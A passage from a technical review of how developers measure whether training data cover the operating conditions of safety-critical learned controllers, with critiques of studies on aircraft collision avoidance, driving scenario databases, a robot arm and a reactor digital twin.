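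Stefani and colleagues say that the removal discards no combination relevant to safety. That seems doubtful for aircraft moving apart, because a network could wrongly advise a pilot to turn back towards the intruder. Giving the previous advisory a single bin can also hide gaps in the data. The network receives this advisory as an input, yet a combination counts as filled even if the data contain only one of the nine possible advisories. Stefani and colleagues also point out that a filled bin shows only that a test took place there, not that the system responded correctly.

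### Comparing proportions

In a second study, Stefani and colleagues compared the distribution of each parameter with a target. Let p be a bin's share of the target, q its share of the data and n the number of rows. They considered three measures:

- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ p ln(p/q). It is zero for a perfect match and has no upper limit. An empty bin would make it infinite, so they replaced q = 0 with one in a million.
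- The chi-squared statistic is χ² = n Σ (q − p)²/p. The associated test rejects the target if a statistic this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.
- Cramér's V is √(χ²/n), which removes the effect of the number of rows.

They rated a KL divergence below 0.05 "Excellent" and one of 0.5 or more "Fail". For V, the corresponding limits were 0.1 and 0.4. Range use is the span of the data as a percentage of the declared range.

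| Parameter | Range use | Bins filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| **Vertical system** | | | | |
| Relative altitude | 92.96% | 89.65% | 1.04 (Fail) | 0.168 (Good) |
| Own climb rate | 87.80% | 64.35% | 1.55 (Fail) | 0.236 (Moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | 374.85% | 100% | 0.0002 (Excellent) | 0.0013 (Excellent) |
| **Horizontal system** | | | | |
| Distance | 173.95% | 100% | 0.024 (Excellent) | 0.021 (Excellent) |
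| Bearing | 100% | 99.41% | 1.12 (Fail) | 0.278 (Moderate) |
| Relative heading | 100% | 95.29% | 1.16 (Fail) | 0.556 (Fail) |
| Intruder's speed | 469.36% | 100% | 0.044 (Excellent) | 0.020 (Excellent) |
| Time to closest approach | 272.62% | 100% | 0.002 (Excellent) | 0.006 (Excellent) |

The altitude data span most of the declared range and fill most of the bins, yet their proportions are far from the target. Most rows have an altitude difference of less than 500 feet, while the target, a normal distribution, spreads out towards 2,800 feet on either side. Range use cannot reveal this, because it depends only on the two most extreme rows. A value above 100% means that some rows lie outside the ODD. (With the stated 100 bins, the share filled should be a whole percentage, and the study doesn't explain why several of the figures are not.)

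Stefani and colleagues accept a parameter only if every bin contains at least one row and both measures are then within their limits. Altitude, climb rate, bearing and relative heading each have at least one empty bin, so they fail the first check regardless of their KL divergence.

### Why the chi-squared test rejected a good match

The chi-squared test rejected even the distribution of time to closest approach, which almost exactly matched the uniform target. With 100 bins, the test rejects when χ² exceeds about 123, and a perfect match produces 99 on average. Suppose half the bins hold 1% more rows than expected and the other half 1% fewer. This mismatch is too small to matter, but it raises the average χ² by 1 with 10,000 rows and by 197 with 1.97 million, so the smaller dataset usually passes and the larger one almost always fails.

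The test also treats every row as an independent observation. Rows from the same encounter are not independent, which can inflate the statistic further.

### Why KL and Cramér's V disagree

The two measures respond to different errors. The KL divergence grows quickly when the data lack something that the target contains. V grows quickly when the data contain too much of something rare. Two invented data sets show the difference, using the formulas and ratings above:

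| Mismatch | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 equally common bins are empty | 0.83 (Fail) | 0.33 (Poor) |
| A condition with 0.1% of the target makes up 5% of the data | 0.046 (Excellent) | 1.55 (Fail) |

The second mismatch may be deliberate, since developers sometimes collect extra examples of a dangerous condition. The KL divergence for the first mismatch depends on the number that replaces zero. If that number were one in ten thousand instead of one in a million, the divergence would be 0.37, rated "Poor" instead of "Fail".

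Stefani and colleagues attribute their mixed ratings to empty bins, but the published values of V don't fit their formula. For the vertical system's time to closest approach, V is 0.0013, which with 1.97 million rows implies a χ² of about 3. The data would easily have passed the test with that χ², but it failed. The values make more sense if the calculation also divided V by the square root of one less than the number of bins, which would limit V to 1 when all bins are equally common. Undoing that division raises the V for altitude from 0.17 to about 1.7, a clear "Fail". Climb rate and bearing would fail too, so most of the disagreement between the two measures would disappear.

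### How far the ratings can be trusted

The target distributions came from expert judgement. The target for the aircraft's own climb rate was a normal distribution, because aircraft rarely climb or descend at extreme rates. The paper acknowledges that the poor results for altitude and climb rate are partly due to targets that were too broad, since realistic encounters cluster at small altitude differences. With targets drawn from recorded air traffic, these results might be much better.

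The limits between ratings have no regulatory standing either. Stefani and colleagues proposed the KL limits themselves and adapted the V limits from conventions that the statistician Jacob Cohen devised for behavioural research. They say that a certification argument would need limits tied to each parameter's importance for safety.

The comparison also treated each parameter separately, so it would miss the absence of fast driving on ice in the test-driver log from the first section. For road surface, that log's KL divergence from the target is 0.002 and its V is 0.06. Both values are even smaller for speed, so the log would be rated "Excellent" on both parameters.

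### What standards and law require

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for complete and representative data in its 2024 guidance. According to Stefani and colleagues, developers must state completeness and representativeness requirements for training, validation and test data (objective DA-04) and confirm that the test data cover the whole operational design domain (DM-08). EASA also expects statistical tests of individual parameters, including chi-squared (DM-07-2), and coverage of pairs of parameters (LM-16), but the guidance doesn't specify how large a mismatch is acceptable. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, the agency's research project on approving machine learning aimed to recommend methods and tools for meeting such requirements.

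This guidance is not yet binding law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to individual fields of aviation. EASA's (2026) summary for a September conference lists the first proposal but not the second. In June, the agency published new draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

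Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also look for gaps in the data and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 10 applies to aircraft and cars only indirectly, because the Act amends the laws for those sectors so that future rules take the Act's requirements into account. EASA responded with NPA 2025-07.

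For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any broken part, such as when a working camera can't see through fog. It leaves manufacturers to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, applies safety engineering to AI in vehicles and includes requirements for data sets. Neither standard sets a minimum share of filled bins or a maximum divergence, nor do Article 10 and EASA's 2024 guidance.

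Aviation has numerical limits for failures. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of a network that detects No Entry signs at airports and warns the crew. A failure with minor consequences may occur at most once in a thousand flight hours. Dividing this allowance among the parts of the system gives the network a maximum failure probability of 0.0002 per flight.

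Pai defines the network's failure probability as the total probability of all inputs to which it responds wrongly. A test with the wrong mix of conditions can therefore underestimate this probability, as with the wet drives in the previous section. Showing that the network meets a numerical limit on failures requires good evidence about the proportion of each condition in operation, even though no rule sets a number for these proportions.

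### When the parameter list is incomplete

The main objection to these checks is that they are only as good as the declared parameters and ranges. If the list omits tyre wear, a log can fill every bin without any data from worn tyres. The two DLR studies covered the same aircraft system, but one allowed altitude differences of up to 1,500 feet and the other up to 2,800, so the same rows would fill a different share of the bins.

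One reply is to make the list more systematically. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance work backwards from hazards. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) derives the network's ODD from a description of how people will operate the system and what each part of it has to do. Both methods still depend on somebody thinking of the hazard or the task.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead derive the domain from recorded operation. Each record i assigns every possible condition a value αᵢ between 0 and 1, which is 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 with distance. The combined value is

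α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N).

If two nearby records each give a condition a value of 0.5, the combined value is 0.75. The method counts a condition as part of the operational design domain (ODD) if its value reaches a threshold. It sets this threshold using separate records, so that it wrongly excludes only a chosen share of them. If engineers know that a condition lies outside the ODD, the method reduces the influence of nearby records until that condition is excluded.

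Deriving the operating domain from recorded driving can capture relationships that separate ranges miss. If the records contain fast driving on dry roads and slow driving on ice, the derived domain can leave out fast driving on ice, while a list of speeds and surfaces would include it. But the derived domain also depends on who did the driving. If developers derive it from the test-driver log and then check the same log against it, any condition the test drivers did not encounter will be missing from both, and coverage will look complete. Deriving the domain from ordinary traffic and checking the training data against it would be safer. With either source, the domain will still omit any variable that nobody recorded.

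### Driving that fits no category

Another reply is to measure how much of the recorded driving the list of categories fails to describe. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes two types of coverage. Type I is how much of the ODD the collected scenarios cover, and Type II is how much of the driving data they cover. A low Type II result can show that the list is too short.

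They tested both on highD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. They treated almost every vehicle in turn as the automated car, which gave 109,986 short recordings. A program searched these for ten categories of scenario, such as another car cutting in, and found over 200,000 examples. It also attached 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left".

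For Type I, they count the scenarios N(L,C) that belong to category C and carry tag L, and choose a desired number n for every combination. Coverage is the average of

min(n, N(L,C))/n

over all tags and categories. Extra examples beyond n therefore cannot make up for a shortage elsewhere. The rarest combination in highD, with 12 examples, was a lane change in front of another vehicle while a surrounding vehicle moved to the right. Coverage is 100% for n = 10, but 96.6% for n = 100 by their published counts.

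The simplest Type II measure, the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario, was about 75%. In the rest, either no other vehicle was doing anything that matched a scenario category or there was no other vehicle. Adding an eleventh category, for driving with no vehicle ahead, raised the share to 100%.

Another Type II measure is the share of nearby vehicles that are main participants in at least one scenario. It was 100% for vehicles in the same lane up to 10 m ahead, but much lower when de Gelder and colleagues included vehicles behind. Only one of the ten scenario categories had a main participant that could stay behind the car throughout, so the measure revealed a type of situation that was largely missing from the list.

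Vague categories make high Type II coverage easy to achieve. As de Gelder and colleagues note, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere" would together cover every moment and describe almost nothing. False detections can also raise measured coverage, and missed ones can lower it. Adding specific categories makes the description more useful, but many of them will have few examples, which makes high Type I coverage harder to reach. Type II coverage can reveal that a category is missing, but it cannot reveal that a sensor is missing because it only considers what the sensors recorded.

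Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, apply the Type I idea to training data for a network that plans a car's path. They describe each scene in the nuPlan driving data by which of nine patterns it contains, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing or entering a roundabout, and label a scene with none of them "unknown". A scene's score is its coverage multiplied by one minus its complexity, which depends on nearby objects and road users. If developers want 100 examples of a combination of patterns and have 50, its coverage is 0.5, and a scene with that combination and a complexity of 0.4 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. They report that the score correlates with how well a trained planner performs.

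Even data that perfectly match the operational design domain (ODD) leave out conditions that the car meets but its designers did not intend. De Gelder and colleagues call the conditions of actual use the target operational domain. They do not measure how much of it an ODD covers, and leave that to future research.

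## Distance, density and model uncertainty as measures of coverage

Developers can measure the distance from each situation the controller may meet to the nearest training example, instead of counting filled bins. Under some assumptions, that distance also sets an upper limit on the controller's error.

### Fill distance

The fill distance h of a data set is the greatest distance from a relevant state to its nearest training example. If a log has a record every 20 cm across the lane, no position is more than 10 cm from a record, so h is 10 cm.

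Let c*(x) be the ideal action in state x and c(x) the learned controller's action. Suppose the two differ by at most e at every training example. Suppose also that the ideal action changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance between states, and the learned action by at most L₂. These rates are called Lipschitz constants. For any relevant state x, let xᵢ be the nearest training example. Then

- c(x) differs from c(xᵢ) by at most L₂h,
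- c(xᵢ) differs from c*(xᵢ) by at most e,
- c*(xᵢ) differs from c*(x) by at most L₁h,

so the learned action in x is wrong by at most

e + (L₁ + L₂)h.

If the ideal steering angle changes by at most 3° per metre of lane position and the network's steering angle by at most 5° per metre, the difference between them changes by at most 8° per metre. With a fill distance of 0.1 m, every lane position considered is within 0.1 m of a training record. If the network is also within 0.2° of the ideal angle at every record, its error is at most 0.2 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.0° at any of those positions.

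The limit holds in every relevant state, including those the controller reaches by its own mistakes, so it also limits how far errors can build up. Suppose the ideal controller removes 20% of any deviation at each step, and the network's steering error pushes the car sideways by at most 1 cm a step. A car that starts in the centre then stays within 1/0.2 = 5 cm of the centre. An average error over an expert's drives does not guarantee such a limit.

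L₁ is hard to determine because nobody knows the ideal controller. The steepest change between two training examples gives only a lower bound on L₁. Sometimes no finite L₁ exists. For example, when an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, the right action may jump from swerving left to swerving right as the car moves by a centimetre. Two identical inputs can also require different actions if the log doesn't record whether the road is wet.

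In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) similarly criticize an earlier method that certifies controllers from expert demonstrations, because it needs dense samples and Lipschitz constants, and engineers can rarely get either. They instead divide a robot's possible states into cells and compute a region for each cell that is certain to contain the robot's next state. They then retrain the controller to reduce the overlap between these regions and the obstacles. The size of any remaining overlap gives an upper bound on how badly the robot can violate safety, however sparse the data. But the computation requires the robot's equations of motion, which a project that relies on learning may not have.

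### The number of examples it takes

Suppose each input variable is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and developers want every input to be within h = 0.1 of a training example. If distance means the largest difference in any single variable, each example covers a cube with sides of 0.2, so five examples per side are enough, or 5^d for d variables. With straight-line distance, the corners of each cube are more than 0.1 from the example at its center, so a regular grid has to be finer.

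| Variables | Examples, largest single difference | Examples, straight-line distance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 25 | 64 |
| 4 | 625 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 4.8 million |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1.1 trillion |

Halving the spacing h between examples on a grid multiplies the number of examples by 2^d, where d is the number of variables. For ten variables, that is a factor of 1,024. A car that records twenty times a second collects 9.8 million records in 136 hours and would need about 15 million hours to collect 1.1 trillion. Real records also cluster along a few paths instead of spreading over a grid.

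These figures apply only if the whole cube matters. A controller that keeps the car near the middle of its lane visits only a small part of the cube, and other parts are physically impossible. A camera image used as input, though, may have a million variables, and no data set can have a small fill distance in all of them.

### Hull, neighbour and density

The convex hull of a data set contains every weighted average of its examples, with weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A point can be inside the hull and still be far from the data. If a log contains only town driving below 50 km/h and motorway driving above 110 km/h, a speed of 80 km/h is inside the hull but more than 30 km/h from the nearest record.

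Nearest-neighbour distance reveals that gap, but it depends on the units. If speed is in metres per second and lane position in metres, a difference of 1 m/s counts as much as a difference of 1 m, although the first hardly matters on a motorway and the second can put a wheel over the lane marking. Even with sensible units, two states a short distance apart can be in different operating regimes. In the wet bend with a 50 m radius, the tyres grip up to about 17.2 m/s, so a record at 17 m/s is only 0.5 m/s from a state at 17.5 m/s, where the car slides.

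Kernel density estimation also takes account of how many examples are nearby. It places a small hill, the kernel K, over each of the n examples and averages them:

p(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(x − xᵢ).

Near-duplicates raise the estimated density without adding information. A car that waits for an hour in the rain at a closed level crossing records 72,000 nearly identical frames, so the density around those frames becomes very high. Dividing by n, the number of records, causes another error. If a log has 20 icy records among 1,000 and developers add 99,000 dry ones, the estimated density on ice falls by a factor of 100, though the log has lost no information about ice.

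In high dimensions, the average of the data can appear better covered than a genuine new example, even though a camera may never produce that average. Suppose each input has 100 independent features with a standard deviation of 1. The average input is about 10 units from a typical training example, while a new input from the same source is about 14 units away. The average input also has a higher estimated density under an ordinary bell-shaped kernel.

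### The dispute about extrapolation

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that interpolation, which they define as predicting for a point inside the convex hull of the training data, almost never happens with more than about 100 dimensions. They therefore dispute the common view among engineers that a network works inside its training data and fails outside it.

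The argument starts from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the examples unless there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already given the geometric reason, that volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outer 5% of the radius.

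Balestriero and colleagues tested whether test images fall inside the hull of the training images more often when described by a trained network's features instead of raw pixels. They used a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features at random, and counted the test images that fell inside the hull.

| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
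|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

These networks classify most ordinary test images correctly, so being outside the hull doesn't by itself indicate failure. Almost every new image from a lane-keeping camera would lie outside the hull, whether or not it resembled the training images. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) likewise calls the hull computation useless for data sets with more dimensions than examples.

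Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the roughly 128 signals in a network's last hidden layer depend on far fewer underlying quantities. He trained a second network to compress those signals into a few numbers and reconstruct them. With only four or eight numbers, the classifier stayed as accurate as before on MNIST and CIFAR. Better classifiers needed fewer numbers. In this reduced space, the vast majority of test images were inside the convex hull of the training images.

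Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated a weakness in this reply. They used eight standard methods to reduce the corners of a many-dimensional cube to two dimensions. No corner of the cube lies in the hull of the others, but many seemed to lie among the rest after the reduction. Bonnasse-Gahot's bottleneck could create the same illusion, although it keeps the information the classifier needs. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that classifying images requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space.

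Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of space, but neither side considers the hull a good predictor of accuracy. Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than the hull did, and that this link was stronger in better models. This supports measuring distance in learned features, but his evidence comes from classifying still images. A controller's learned features may also omit whatever did not affect its actions during training. A network trained only on dry roads may give a wet road almost the same features as a dry one, so the measured distance between them will be small.

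### Measuring distance by lost performance

Distance between conditions can also be defined by how much performance a controller loses when it moves from one to the other. *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a training condition as covering another condition if a controller designed for the first loses no more than a set amount of performance in the second. It describes ordinary distance as an unreliable predictor of this loss. Ordinary distance is also the same in both directions, while the loss depends on which condition the controller was designed for. For example, a controller trained to brake early on wet roads also stops in time on dry ones, but one trained on dry roads fails to stop in time on wet ones.

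They then ask how many training conditions it takes to cover all the others if each training condition has its own controller. They tested this on a weight on a spring with a damper, varying the stiffness and damping, and on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, varying the pole length and cart mass. For each condition they made a group of controllers (30 for the spring, five for CartPole) and required all of them to stay within the allowed loss. The table gives the number of conditions that a step-by-step selection needed to cover a fixed grid.

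| How the covered region was determined | Spring | CartPole |
|---|---:|---:|
| Measured performance at every grid point | 4 | 31 |
| Largest circle that met the tolerance, up to a fixed radius | 40 | 95 |
| Circle based on an estimate of how fast performance falls | 139 | 229 |

A distance-based measure can require far more data than the controller needs, because performance can fall quickly in one direction and slowly in another. In CartPole, one covered region stretched much further along the cart's mass than along the pole's length. Requiring each covered region to be a circle of limited size multiplied the number of spring controllers by ten.

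The paper's general upper limit still grows steeply with the number of varying conditions. For d conditions and an allowed loss of ε, the limit grows as 1/ε^d once ε is small. Halving ε then quadruples the limit for two conditions and multiplies it by 1,024 for ten.

These counts don't measure how many training conditions a single controller needs, because each selected condition had its own controller. The loss is also relative to performance in the training condition, so a controller that fails in every condition shows no loss and is treated as covering all of them. Developers also have to run the controller in the new condition to measure the loss, which usually requires a simulator that represents that condition.

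### Distance and validation loss on a real robot arm

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) tested distance to training examples on a real robot. A low-cost SO-101 arm had to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket while two red balls lay nearby. An operator recorded 225 demonstrations and set 25 aside. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the rest. The validation analysis used 930 trials of 82 trained controllers, all starting from the same ten arrangements of the balls.

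In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), success rose with the amount of data, though unevenly. ACT, a network trained from scratch to predict sequences of actions, succeeded in 1 of 40 trials with 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 with 100. The pretrained π0.5 started at 16 of 40, reached 28 of 40 (70%) with 25 demonstrations, and then stayed near that rate.

Cowling located the balls in the camera images and measured the distance from each held-out green ball to the nearest one in the training data. The median distance fell from 19 mm with 12 demonstrations to 12 mm with 50 and 5 mm with 200. Position on a table has two dimensions, so this distance should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. Going from 12 to 200 demonstrations should therefore divide it by about 4.1, giving 4.6 mm, close to the measured value. In ten dimensions, the same increase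 in data would reduce the distance by only about a quarter.

| Arrangement | Distance to nearest of the 12 smallest-set balls | Success, all policies and data sizes |
|---|---:|---:|
| N02 | 9 mm | 45% |
| N00 | 38 mm | 25% |
| N03 | 60 mm | 22% |

Across all ten arrangements, the rank correlation between this distance and success was −0.63, where −1 would mean that every increase in distance went with lower success. With so few arrangements, this fell just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.053). Among policies with the same number of demonstrations, the correlation averaged only −0.26 (p = 0.08). It was −0.53 with 12 demonstrations and 0.15 with 200. With 200, every arrangement had a training ball within 11 mm. Distance may therefore matter when examples are sparse but have little effect once they are close enough together.

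N03 is a doubtful case because its green ball was partly out of the camera's view, which alone could explain the low success. It also shows that hull and distance can give different measures of coverage. Even with 200 demonstrations, N03 lay just outside the hull, the area spanned by the training balls, although the nearest training ball was 6 mm away.

Validation loss, the usual check on unseen demonstrations, predicted success less well than its reputation suggests. To compare policies trained with different losses, Cowling also measured the average difference between each policy's actions and the operator's on the 25 held-out demonstrations. The table shows how this difference correlated with success on the robot. The middle column gives the correlation expected if success depended only on the number of demonstrations.

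| Policy | All its controllers | Expected from number of demonstrations | Controllers trained on the same data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion policy, trimmed data | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion policy, original data | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Once the number of demonstrations a policy had seen was known, its error did not help predict its success. Among policies trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower error succeeded less often (a correlation of +0.90 between error and success), partly because the policies were scored over different numbers of future steps. The diffusion policy trained on the original data had the lowest error but succeeded in 3 of 110 trials.

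That policy never moved the arm in 96% of its trials. Each demonstration began with a pause (median 2.8 seconds) before the operator moved, and the policy had learned to wait. The held-out demonstrations contained the same pause, so waiting counted as correct. After Cowling removed the pauses from the training data, success in matched models rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70.

No measure of distance or density would have revealed this fault. The arm's resting position appeared in every demonstration, and the pauses made up 17.4% of all frames, so it was among the best-covered states in the data. But the lighting was unfamiliar, because the tests took place in roughly half the light of the recordings, and a distance based only on the ball's position doesn't include that difference. In a separate test with brighter light, the same kind of policy started in 16 of 50 trials, compared with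 2 of 50 in dim light.

Held-out error predicted success once the arm had started moving. Among the trials in which SmolVLA moved, the correlation between its error and success was −0.81. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had similar errors and succeeded in 71% and 73% of the trials in which they moved, although SmolVLA succeeded in only 38% of all its trials.

The evidence comes from one task, one arm and one operator. Most controllers were tested ten times, and Cowling found that repeating the ten trials with the same controller changed the number of successes by two on average. Training length was also fixed, so each frame was used about 17 times less often in training with 200 demonstrations than with 12.

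### Disagreement between networks

Measuring distance requires choosing a space and units. Another approach is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. The networks should give similar answers where data are plentiful, because they all have to fit those data, but nothing forces them to agree where data are missing. The spread of their answers estimates epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that comes from lack of data.

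A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, consists of M networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. If network m predicts μₘ(x), the ensemble's answer is the average μ(x), and its uncertainty is the standard deviation

σ(x) = √[(1/M) × Σ μₘ(x)² − μ(x)²].

Suppose five networks output steering angles of 2.0°, 2.1°, 1.9°, 2.0° and 2.0°. The average is 2.0° and the standard deviation, σ, is 0.06°. For an unfamiliar image, they might output 1°, 4°, −2°, 3° and 0°, with an average of 1.2° and a σ of 2.1°.

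Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. It normally ends with training, but the Monte Carlo version keeps it on and passes the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time. The spread of the outputs is the estimate of uncertainty. This takes less training time than an ensemble, but the thinned networks share their weights and are less independent than an ensemble's members.

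According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), deep ensembles have become the standard comparison for other methods because of their results on several benchmarks, though their lead narrows when the individual networks are well calibrated. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that neither method compares a new input with the training inputs. Developers have to test whether disagreement rises as inputs move away from the training data.

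### The reactor study

*Data Coverage Assessment on Neural Network Based Digital Twins for Autonomous Control* (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2023) assesses data coverage for a system that recommends actions to nuclear reactor operators. The system's neural networks estimate the peak temperature in the centre of the fuel, which no sensor measures, from 12 measured quantities such as pump speeds, flow rates and coolant temperatures. The recommendations depend on this estimate, although the networks are not the controller.

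The data came from GOTHIC, a program that simulates the flow of heat and fluids, and the study treats its results as the truth. The simulations modeled Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho with two main pumps. In each simulated accident, pump 1 slows and less coolant reaches the core. Pump 2 may speed up to compensate.

For the first experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a plain network on 42 accidents in which pump 2 sped up to more than 130% of its normal speed. They then evaluated it on three groups of accidents:

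- Six in which pump 2 reached only 105–121%, so the fuel got hotter.
- Four much like the training accidents, with pump 2 at 137% or 141%.
- Three in which pump 1 stopped completely and pump 2 did not speed up at all.

They counted a moment as covered if the network's temperature estimate was accurate there, and tested whether low uncertainty could identify those moments. They did not label the whole second group covered and the others uncovered, because every accident starts from a similar state, so even a severe one may look familiar for the first minute. This tests whether uncertainty predicts error, not whether it shows that the training data contain similar cases.

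Wang and colleagues set both the uncertainty limit and the error limit at the value that 99% of training records stayed below. Besides dropout, they tried stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every training update and, after an initial phase, saves many versions of the network. The table shows how many of the inaccurate estimates each method flagged as uncertain.

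| Evaluation accidents | Dropout | SGLD |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pump 2 at 105–121% | 2,442 of 2,482 | 3,159 of 3,201 |
| Similar to training | 0 of 79 | 57 of 161 |
| Pump 2 did not speed up | 3,809 of 3,815 | 3,987 of 3,991 |
| All | 6,251 of 6,376 | 7,203 of 7,353 |

Both methods flagged 98% of inaccurate estimates overall, but nearly all of these came from accidents far outside the training data. Dropout flagged none of the 79 inaccurate estimates in familiar accidents. Those errors were below 5 °C, so they may have been harmless, but the overall rate is weak evidence that either method detects subtle gaps in the training data.

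The second experiment used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence of measurements, and more varied accidents. Wang and colleagues trained it on 54 accidents and evaluated it on 14 others, in which pump 1 was slower or pump 2 responded more weakly than in training. They compared SGLD with two ensembles of ten networks each. One ensemble also predicted the noise in its own answers.

When both the error limit and the uncertainty limit were set from the training data, the methods flagged 88–94% of inaccurate estimates. Wang and colleagues considered this unsatisfactory, so they raised the error limit to 1.5 °C for the noise-predicting ensemble and 2 °C for the other methods. They then chose the uncertainty limit that minimised a weighted total of missed errors and false alarms, in which a missed error counted three times as much as a false alarm. The table compares the original and adjusted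 uncertainty limits, both with the raised error limits.

| Method | Uncertainty limit | Inaccurate estimates flagged | Accurate estimates flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ensemble | From training data | 5,766 of 5,766 | 2,177 of 5,812 |
| | Adjusted | 5,603 of 5,766 | 68 of 5,812 |
| Ensemble with noise | From training data | 5,805 of 5,805 | 1,805 of 5,773 |
| | Adjusted | 5,802 of 5,805 | 86 of 5,773 |
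| SGLD | From training data | 6,502 of 6,690 | 1,085 of 4,888 |
| | Adjusted | 6,471 of 6,690 | 856 of 4,888 |

The adjusted figures are very good, especially for the ensemble with noise, but optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose the limits on the same 14 accidents that they used to report the results. They set the adjusted uncertainty limit for both ensembles far above any uncertainty in the training data, and they warn against choosing such a limit lightly.

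The rows with the original uncertainty limit are more useful to a developer, who has to set the limit before seeing the new accidents. With that limit, neither ensemble missed an error above 1.5 or 2 °C, but they also flagged 31–37% of the accurate estimates. Operators who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them.

### Networks that agree and are wrong

The main objection to using disagreement is that several networks can make the same mistake. Research since 2023 has strengthened this objection, though earlier results also supported it. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) found that a dropout method's uncertainty stayed very small for most test points even as they moved away from the training data. When one input was far enough outside the training range, all the methods it tested, including ensembles, underestimated their errors.

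*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined ensembles of networks that process data with a graph structure, such as readings from linked sensors. The networks in an ensemble had different weights after training but computed nearly the same function. They continued to agree when the inputs shifted and their errors grew.

Disagreement between ensemble members may be a less reliable sign of unfamiliar inputs when the networks are larger. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), each of ten members was an average of up to 64 small networks. As the number in each average grew, the members disagreed less, even far from the training data. This is expected, since averaging 64 independent answers reduces their spread by a factor of eight but leaves any shared error in place. Disagreement also became less useful for telling one collection of images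 from another. A very large network may act like such an average internally, in which case large networks would disagree less for the same reason.

More data can have a similar effect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grows, because uncertainty about the model's weights shrinks. In the earlier braking example with no rain sensor, ten networks trained on 10,000 records would all give close to 45 m and brake 20 m too late on a wet road.

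Adding a rain sensor doesn't guarantee that the networks will disagree in the rain either. If the sensor always read zero in training, its weights never affected the output, so training left them at their random starting values. These values differ between networks, so the networks give different answers on the first rainy day. But developers often use weight decay, which shrinks unused weights towards zero. All the networks then ignore the sensor and agree in the rain. Kang and colleagues found that the outputs of image networks tend to drift towards the same average answer far from the training data, so these networks may also agree there.

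The reactor results show that disagreement can still work, at least when the new cases extend measured quantities such as pump speed. Developers can check their own system by leaving a known condition, such as ice, out of training and seeing whether the networks disagree more wherever their errors grow. They should use separate drives to set the limit for a runtime alarm and to report how well it works. Developers have to repeat the test for each condition, because success with ice does not guarantee success with fog, and they can't run it for conditions they never recorded.

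## Testing the controller before deployment

Developers can check the data by counting bins, measuring distances and comparing networks without running the controller. Once the controller runs, its own actions determine which states occur, so developers have to follow these checks with a closed-loop test.

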